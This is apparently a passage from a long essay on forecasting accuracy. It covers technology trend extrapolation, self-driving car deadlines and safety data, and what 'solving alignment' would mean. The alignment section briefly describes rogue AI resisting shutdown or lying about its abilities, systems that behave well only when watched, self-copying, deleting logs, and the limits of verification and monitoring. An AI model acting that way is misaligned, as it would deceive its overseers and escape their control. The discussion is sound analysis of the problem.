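A fairer approach is to collect many forecasts before looking at how they turned out, and then score them all. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did this in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early. In the software surveys and student experiments, by contrast, people mostly underestimated. The results may differ because technology forecasters are often predicting other people's work. The observers in Buehler's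 experiment were also predicting other people's work, and they did not show the usual optimism either.

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, and only two clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If an expert says fusion power will work and will arrive in 2045, the first claim may deserve more trust than the second.

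In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported on forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Expert assessors rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. This was a success for forecasts made more than twenty years ahead, but the task was easier than naming a completion date, because the forecasters mostly had to describe what armies would have by a given year, and the assessors had to interpret some loosely worded predictions.

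Muehlhauser describes a 2012 study by Carie Mullins as the most exhaustive review of old technology forecasts he had seen. It too suggests that extrapolating a measured trend is usually more accurate than asking experts.

### From a trend to a date

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how accurate such extrapolations are. They collected historical costs for 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels. For each technology and every possible starting year, they fitted a trend to the preceding years only and compared its forecast with what happened.

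Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock that never wears off. In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the slope slightly wrong, and it dominates at long range because a wrong slope does more damage each year. After a correction for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution fairly closely. A forecaster can therefore say in advance how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be, which almost nobody can do for a completion forecast.

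Suppose the cost of some technology falls by about 10 percent a year, with yearly shocks of about 15 percent, and the forecaster has 30 years of data. The typical error in a ten-year forecast is then a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Many investors would find that useful. But in a forecast of when the cost will reach a given level, the same error amounts to more than five years either way, because the cost takes that long to fall by a factor of 1.7.

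This assumes that everyone agrees on the threshold. If experts disagree by a factor of two about how cheap the technology must become before people adopt it, their dates will differ by another seven years. If they disagree by a factor of ten, the dates will differ by 23 years, even though they all use the same trend. The shift in years is the logarithm of the factor they disagree by, divided by the yearly rate of change, so the choice of threshold matters more when the trend is slow.

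Old forecasts of human-level AI show how unreliable extrapolating a trend can be. Forecasters used the fairly regular fall in the price of computing to estimate when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become affordable. Muehlhauser lists the answers that the research group AI Impacts had collected by 2015. One method implied that such computers were already available for about $3 an hour. Others gave dates around 2019, between 2027 and 2055, or between 2042 and 2087. Estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude, and the methods also used different prices. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser spoke to thought that software would be the bottleneck, in which case even an accurate hardware forecast might not predict when human-level AI would arrive.

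A newer trend is the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In March 2025 METR, which ran the trials of developers using AI tools, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and recorded how often each AI model succeeded at them. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024.

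Extending those two rates from one hour in March 2025 gives the following dates.

| Chosen threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | December 2026 | March 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2029 | Late 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2031 | Late 2028 |

Moving the threshold from a month to a year adds only about one or two years to the forecast, because the trend is so fast. Requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent would add roughly another 9 to 16 months, because METR found that horizons at 80 percent were about five times shorter.

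Progress has so far been faster than the projections in both columns. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the slower trend implied three hours and the faster one about seven. However, METR's interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because its test had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model well. Forecasting from a trend requires good measurements as well as a steady trend.

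Nobody knows what time horizon on METR's tasks, if any, would correspond to an AI system that could replace a team of researchers. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and come with a clear way to score the result, while real research projects often have neither feature.

Forecasts from late 2026 still vary widely. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040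 refer to different thresholds, matching the best experts and automating all work, which may explain part of the ten-year gap.

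## Driverless cars: missed deadlines and measurable safety

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car drives itself without needing a person to take over, but only within its operating domain (a stated set of roads, places and conditions). A Level 5 car could go anywhere a person can drive, and nobody claims to have built one. In the 2010s, car and technology companies gave many dates for self-driving cars, often without making clear which level they meant.

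### What the industry forecast

| Made | Company | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Driverless rides opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | None on sale by 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing fleets in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
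| 2016 | BMW | Fully automated driving in mass-produced cars by 2021 | The cars still needed a driver |
| 2017 | Cruise (General Motors) | Large driverless taxi fleets in dense cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM closed the service in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo (formerly Google's project) | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day, within a few years | Just over 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |

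If a service in one city counts, Google's forecast came true after about eight years instead of five, an overrun ratio of 1.6. The forecast is still unfulfilled if "ordinary people" meant people in general. On a generous reading, Google's project met the deadline, because it had begun giving rides to selected members of the public in 2017, with an employee behind the wheel.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has collected 20 forecasts that industry executives made around 2017. Eighteen had target dates of 2025 or earlier, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that none of those has come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as self-driving if a remote worker sometimes helps it. The eighteen failures are also weaker evidence than eighteen unrelated ones would be, because the companies were all waiting for the same technology and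 their executives could read each other's announcements.

### Tesla's moving date

Tesla began selling a package called Full Self-Driving in late 2016. It launched the package with a staged video and said the technology already existed and only needed validation, according to Fortune (2025). Chief executive Elon Musk's later forecasts included full autonomy by 2018, a million robotaxis by 2020 and unsupervised driving by June 2025, as Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) recounts.

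Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, but with an employee in each car who could intervene. Musk said the service would reach half of the US population by the end of that year. According to Electrek (2026), it then covered only part of Austin. In October 2025 Musk forecast 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling a fleet of roughly 30.

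In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of driving data. The date when Tesla's cars will reach that total is easy to forecast from a trend, but nobody has shown that 10 billion miles is enough. In April he guessed that unsupervised driving would reach customers' own cars "probably in the fourth quarter". In October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, changed this to the second quarter of 2027, a delay of about six months, so the expected wait was as long as it had been in April.

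Tesla had also narrowed what it was promising. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) explains that owners would add their cars to a taxi fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates. In October 2026 the fleet served mostly small parts of six metropolitan areas and largely stayed off highways. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) counts 34 cars in the Houston zone. Electrek, which published these articles, is a harsh critic of Tesla, but the 2026 dates come from Tesla's own calls with investors. There is now no date for the car that Tesla's first customers expected, which would take them anywhere while they slept.

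### Sales promises and permits

Tesla's dates helped sell cars and software, which makes them poor evidence of how well engineers forecast. A seller can profit from an early date even if it proves wrong. Some owners paid up to $10,000 for Full Self-Driving on cars with the Hardware 3 computer. In April 2026 Musk admitted that this computer cannot support unsupervised driving because it has an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth (The Driven, 2026). He added that Tesla had once thought it could. If so, Tesla made an honest forecasting error, but it had charged customers as though the outcome were certain. Some customers have sued, alleging that Tesla misled them.

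A company can also meet a sales date without finishing the technology. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla may deliver its Cybercab to customers by the end of 2026, before they can use it.

Ford, Nissan and the others also had reasons to sound confident, since investors were rewarding carmakers that seemed to be ahead. But they hadn't taken customers' money for the feature, so dropping a target date did them less harm.

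Companies often add that a date depends on regulators. Comparing places with different rules can help separate regulatory delay from technical delay. When Tesla started in Austin, Texas let companies run driverless cars without a special state permit. Tesla still put a safety monitor in the passenger seat, which the rules did not require, so at least part of the delay was technical. By October 2025 it had reported at least seven accidents in a fleet of about 30 cars. California does require a safety driver in Tesla's cars. Lambert says this is because Tesla doesn't want to share the data that California demands from companies running more automated cars. Waymo had accepted those terms, so the rule was an obstacle that a company could overcome.

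Waymo's growth in Phoenix also suggests that permits were only part of the problem. Arizona had welcomed driverless cars, but Waymo still took four years to go from 74,000 driverless miles there in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. It had to buy cars and build depots as well as improve the software.

Sometimes the two kinds of delay have the same cause. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the person along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM later closed the service. The suspension was a regulatory stop, but regulators imposed it because of a safety failure and Cruise's lack of openness about it.

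### A sceptic's record

Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a forecaster who gave very late dates for everything would rarely be wrong. Brooks's record is still informative because he often named years that others thought too pessimistic.

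His most clearly wrong prediction about driverless cars was too pessimistic. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He does not fully concede, because remote staff help the cars, and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He has added a scoring category for events that seem to have happened but rely on people behind the scenes. A commenter in calvinfo's forum thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* calls this rules-lawyering.

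The criticism is partly fair. Brooks has good reason to track remote help, because it affects a taxi service's costs and how it handles emergencies. But most people who asked in 2018 when they could hail a car with no driver would say that this has happened.

Brooks was too optimistic about electric cars. He predicted that they would reach 30 percent of US sales no earlier than 2027, but in the third quarter of 2025 they made up only 10.5 percent, even with buyers hurrying to claim an expiring tax credit. He counts this as an error, although his wording allows any later date.

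Other sceptics claimed too soon that they had been proved right. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* said that robotaxi doubters had been "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered the cars off the streets. Cruise had stopped, but Waymo kept operating, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

### How many situations are still unseen

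Fortune reports that Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors there are "a lot of edge cases that only happen very, very rarely". A company can estimate how often it will encounter new edge cases, even though it cannot list them in advance.

The method comes from the British codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a team has logged N events, and n₁ types of event appear exactly once in the log, then

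chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose that a team's cars have logged 20 unusual events: debris in the road seven times, a cyclist riding the wrong way five times, dead traffic lights three times, a police officer directing traffic twice, and a loose horse, a flooded underpass and a sofa in the road once each. Three types occurred only once, so the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 3/20, or 15 percent. If the cars have an unusual event every 1,000 miles, they should meet a new type roughly every 6,700 miles.

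This works because an event chosen at random from the 20, had it arrived last, would have been new only if none of the other 19 was of the same type. That is true of only the horse, the underpass and the sofa. With so few events the estimate is very rough, but it improves as the log grows.

The chance that the next event is of a new type can fall slowly even as the log grows much longer. Suppose the second most common type is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. The chance then falls with the square root of the number of events logged, so the team needs about 100 times as many events to reduce it from 15 percent to 1.5 percent. If the fleet also drives 100 times as many miles a day by then, it will meet ten times as many new types each day as at the start. The engineers may feel that they are falling behind even though each mile is less likely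 to bring a new type of event.

The estimate assumes that future events come from the same roads and conditions as past ones, so a log from Phoenix can't be used to predict surprises in a snowy city. It also depends on how finely the team sorts events into types. If a sofa and a mattress count as different types of obstacle, the log will contain more types seen only once.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed that a familiar type of event can still cause a new kind of failure. Any log of single events would have listed dead traffic lights as a known type long before, and Waymo had designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late. Waiting cars blocked busy junctions until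 Waymo paused the service.

### Why disengagement counts were a poor measure

For years, the most widely quoted numbers on driverless cars came from California's annual disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over during a test or the software hands back control. Journalists and investors used miles driven per disengagement as a proxy for safety.

Miles per disengagement can be a misleading guide to which driverless-car company is ahead. The forum commenter who criticised Brooks gives 2024 figures of about 10,000 miles for Waymo and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. Yet Waymo was already running a large driverless service for the public, and Brooks puts Zoox about two years behind.

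A company driving on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements than an equally good one driving downtown. A takeover made out of caution also counts as much as one that prevents a death. Companies could improve their figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. And because the reports cover testing, they leave out the driverless trips that passengers take and the remote help those cars receive.

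Crashes are a better measure because people want to avoid them, and a company has less control over which ones it counts. But serious crashes are rare, so it takes a long time to measure their rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a chance r of causing some rare event, such as a death, in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

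e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3.

After n miles without an event, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one fleet in twenty would have driven n miles without an event. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to rare failures of AI agents.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435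 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

They also asked how far the cars would have to drive to answer harder questions.

| What the test has to show | Miles needed, for deaths | Miles needed, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million |

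The first two rows use 95 percent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 percent chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. This is right for deaths if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, but a large improvement is much easier to detect. If the cars' true death rate were 80 percent below that of human drivers, a 580-million-mile test that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87 percent chance of showing that the cars are safer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and others, rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure does not need that approximation.

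The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same for the whole test, but companies keep updating it. A company that restarted the count after every update would never finish, but if it never restarted the count, millions of safe miles driven by earlier versions could obscure the danger of a new one.

### How Waymo made safety measurable

Waymo made its safety measurable by restricting where its cars drive and by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same places and publishes its mileage and crash lists, so outsiders can check the comparison.

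By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less common.

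The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of all their injury crashes, and better software can do less to prevent them when the other driver fails to stop.

Although 271 million miles is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first example, it doesn't settle the question of deaths. Their example required a record with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In one fatal crash in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo counts such crashes regardless of fault, and says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates.

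### Which human drivers to compare with

The human figure of 3.77 is an estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who developed the method at Waymo, start with police-reported crashes that involve the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places, as Waymo's cars. They increase the injury figures because drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

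The choice of baseline matters much more for individual cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly steady across the five cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Its rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet the reported improvement is 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix.

In a separate study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or test vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and counted doubtful cases as reportable. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers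 (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75 percent).

The two analyses can be compared directly on crashes with injuries.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Human drivers in San Francisco only | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The overall reductions are almost identical, but the two human baselines for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, and uses unadjusted police reports, while Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, because comparing downtown taxis with suburban commuters would be unfair. Still, the difference between the baselines is a reason to trust the overall result more than any city's percentage. Counting crashes of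 all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a rate 3 percent higher than human drivers' in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

Both comparisons are biased in Waymo's favour because its cars often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates are also down by 82 percent, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

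The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating that average does not make a car "safe". The standard has also risen over time. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because people were driving better-designed cars.

Together, the studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates. IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The result can't be extended to Tesla or Zoox, because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and only Waymo published enough data for the study to use.

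### Blocked roads, recalls and freeways

Crash statistics leave out some of the harm that a stopped car can do. The Verge (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies rarely have to report such incidents to the federal government, so the incidents don't affect the 82 percent figure. Most of the disruption from the San Francisco power cut doesn't affect it either.

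Driverless cars can also have a good average crash record despite known faults, because even a serious fault may cause few crashes in the miles driven so far. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that Waymo had no fix yet for one of the two faults behind the recalls.

Waymo has forecast small extensions of its service fairly well. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. But each extension can introduce situations that the earlier record didn't cover. Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and includes almost no driving in snow because the five cities it covers get very little.

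On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo had offered freeway rides to some passengers since late 2025, so it had to return to a part of the job that had looked finished.

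## What "solving alignment" would mean, and the dates people have given

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because people largely agree on what an injury crash is. Alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as solving alignment, so two people who give different dates may be forecasting different events.

### Proposed end states

One of the more precise definitions comes from the philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* It concerns superintelligent AI, which is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. On this definition, people have solved the problem if four things are true:

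- Rogue AIs have not taken control from people. An AI is rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about what it can do.
- People have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as much faster medical research, whether or not they choose to use it.
- Somebody has built superintelligent agents.
- People can safely get those agents to do the useful things they are capable of.

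Carlsmith also names two other ways to escape disaster.

| Outcome without loss of control | Superintelligent agents built? | Can people safely use their main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | There are none to use |
| Handling it | Yes | No, only for some tasks or under tight restrictions |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes |

A solution in this sense need not work for later, more powerful systems, be cheap enough to compete with reckless developers, or keep people safe for even a few decades. One company could solve the problem while another company's rogue AI is already loose. Carlsmith accepts these limits because people would then have safe superintelligent help with the remaining problems. Under this definition, a forecast of a solution in 2030 could be correct even if a catastrophe followed in 2031.

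*What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022) sets a much higher standard. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, saw two ways to keep all future AI systems aligned. Alignment research could stay ahead of AI capabilities forever, one generation of models at a time, in which case the work never ends. Or researchers could find a solution that works however capable AI becomes. That would require a mathematical theory of what it means for a system to be aligned with a person, a fair process for finding out what people value, training methods that produce fully aligned systems, and tools for proving that a particular system is fully aligned.

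The work would then end with a proof of the theorem "this system is fully aligned", a stopping point as clear as the one for Fermat's last theorem. But Leike did not know how to begin on the theory. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, just stating the theorem would take at least 175 gigabytes, and the proof would have to cover about 10^10,000 possible inputs. The theorem would also have to include people's values, probably as another neural network that had learned them imperfectly, so a valid proof could show that the system meets the wrong standard.

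In practice, Leike was aiming for a system aligned enough to do alignment research without causing harm or seizing power. He now works at Anthropic and still has this goal. Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people can check the work of an AI researcher of roughly human ability, because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence on their own, such a system could too.

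This lower target is easier to test, but reaching it would begin a second project of unknown length. A commenter on Leike's essay objects that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would lack the independent criticism that helps human scientists catch errors. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, supports the plan in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but warns that the hard problems may arrive while automated researchers still need a lot of human help. He adds that aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of those problems.

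Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that "solving alignment" describes the goal clearly. The first rocket to the Moon can be judged by whether it gets there, so nobody needs to ask whether engineers will solve "rocket alignment" before they launch it. He suggests that a better question might be what share of the resources AI systems control ends up serving human purposes.

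Unlike a yes-or-no definition, that question allows for partial success. The rocket comparison has a weakness, though, because everyone can see whether a rocket has reached the Moon, while an AI system that behaves well only when watched looks just like an aligned one until it gets a chance to misbehave.

### The argument that alignment has no end

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment is a permanent task because people disagree about values, hold values that conflict with each other, and change their minds. AI systems may also change people's values. If using AI agents every day makes people more willing to let them act alone, a system that once overstepped its limits may later count as aligned without having changed. Lehman saw the same feedback in software, where a program changes what its users want from it.

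Judging AI systems by their results does not remove the difficulty. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. If transformers eventually do great harm, anyone judging by results would have to call that system misaligned, although nobody in 2000 could have foreseen the harm. Großmann therefore wants people to set the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.

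Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that people choose through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says people would then have to agree on what is fair. People already live with a version of this difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but as Leike notes, voting is still meaningful.

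Even with a fixed target, no general method can verify that an AI system meets it. Suppose a checker could determine, for any system, whether it would ever delete its own logs. For any computer program, someone could build a system that runs the program and deletes its own logs only if the program stops. The checker's answer would then show whether the program stops. No procedure can determine that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

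That proof applies to systems that can run any program with unlimited memory. For a fixed network that accepts inputs of limited length, a checker could in principle try every input, but it would never get through 10^10,000 of them. Großmann cites results showing that checking even simple networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the problems at the centre of the P versus NP question. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

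Developers can also monitor a system while people use it, but Großmann points to similar limits there. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their result rules out an efficient filter that works for every model, but because these models were specially built, it is weak evidence about how well filters work on a typical one.

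Rare failures add up when many people use a system. If it fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure. A hundred rude replies a day would be a nuisance, but a hundred attempts by the system to copy itself to other computers could be disastrous, because one successful copy might make many more.

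Großmann's last argument is that individually aligned systems may still do harm together. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Groups of these models achieved business goals better than single models did, but their solutions were less ethical. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are evidence for the weaker claim that today's safety training does not reliably carry over to groups.

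*Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* made a related argument earlier, comparing alignment to marriage, parenting and peace between nations, which people maintain without ever finishing. A commenter replied that a system that could maintain such things competently would count as a solution. The reply has some force, since an engineer can finish building a thermostat even though the job of keeping a house warm never ends. But an AI system that maintained its own alignment would be much harder to check than a thermostat, because people would have to trust it to adjust to values they do not hold yet.

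### Narrower targets

The verification theorems rule out a method that works for every possible system, but developers choose which systems to build. They could put a model behind a small program that passes on only the actions on an approved list, and prove that the program works correctly without understanding the model. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

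A proof of this kind covers the listed actions, not their consequences. Großmann describes a group of hackers trying to attack an unfamiliar type of software. An AI system might explain how the software is organised, interpret its logs and adapt existing code. Each piece of help could be acceptable by itself, but together they might make the attack possible.

A 2024 proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would deal with consequences too. It combines a model of the world, a definition of safety and a verifier that calculates how likely the AI system is to stay within that definition. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, which is hard to get right outside a controlled setting. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), David Dalrymple, who led the proposal, has since moved away from an agenda centred on formal verification,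 though he still considers verified software essential.

Disagreement about values matters less when "solving alignment" is defined more narrowly. People with very different politics can agree that AI systems should not seize power by force or fraud. Carlsmith describes typical loss-of-control scenarios as so flagrant that nearly everyone involved would recognise that something had gone terribly wrong. His definition therefore avoids much of the argument about whose values to use.

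Carlsmith's end state doesn't avoid the verification problem, because people would still have to establish that a superintelligent agent won't turn on them later. Developers may therefore have no rule for when to stop. They could reach the end state without knowing it, or wrongly believe they had reached it.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving alignment for superintelligence within four years. It created a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. According to AXRP's *24* (2023), the team planned to first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

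Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. The goal resembles the American fusion plan of 1976, whose dates assumed levels of funding that Congress did not provide. If July 2027 passes without a solution, that will be weak evidence about how hard alignment is. It will still count against the forecast, because anyone who sets a four-year goal for a company is also predicting that the company will support the work that long.

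By June 2026, 218 people had answered Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*. Together they gave a 1 percent chance that OpenAI would announce a solution to the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment by June 30, 2027. This question is easy to resolve because it depends only on an announcement. OpenAI could announce a solution that does not work, and a working solution from another organisation would not affect the result.

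### Safety timelines and person-years

People in AI safety have given many dates for human-level AI and very few for solving alignment. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of the field and drew both kinds of forecast on a whiteboard. Very few of them had ever analysed when alignment would be solved, and those who gave a date settled on 2037.

The organisers turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. They compared it with a Metaculus forecast for an early form of human-level AI and calculated a 58.73 percent chance that alignment would come first. The two decimal places are misleadingly precise for a number based on a few guesses. The curve also implies a 7 percent chance that somebody had solved alignment before 2022, and a 16 percent chance that somebody would do so before 2027.

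A commenter objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent. They almost certainly aren't, because more capable AI can help with alignment research, and a race to build it can take time and people away from that work. The organisers presented the number as an illustration and asked readers for better ways to measure progress.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other problems instead of giving a date. His scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. Hubinger places alignment at the steam-engine level or below if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He thinks it may well be as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. A harder problem on this scale doesn't always take longer. Making steam engines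 reasonably safe took about two centuries, while Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing.

In 2026 an alignment researcher tried to put numbers on Olah's scale by estimating how many years of full-time work each problem had taken.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Apollo, including earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
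| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 1971 to 2026 |
| Alignment and AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 2001 to 2026 |

The researcher got these numbers by asking AI models for rough estimates. The range for alignment runs from the lowest to the highest of several answers, with a middle value of about 10,000.

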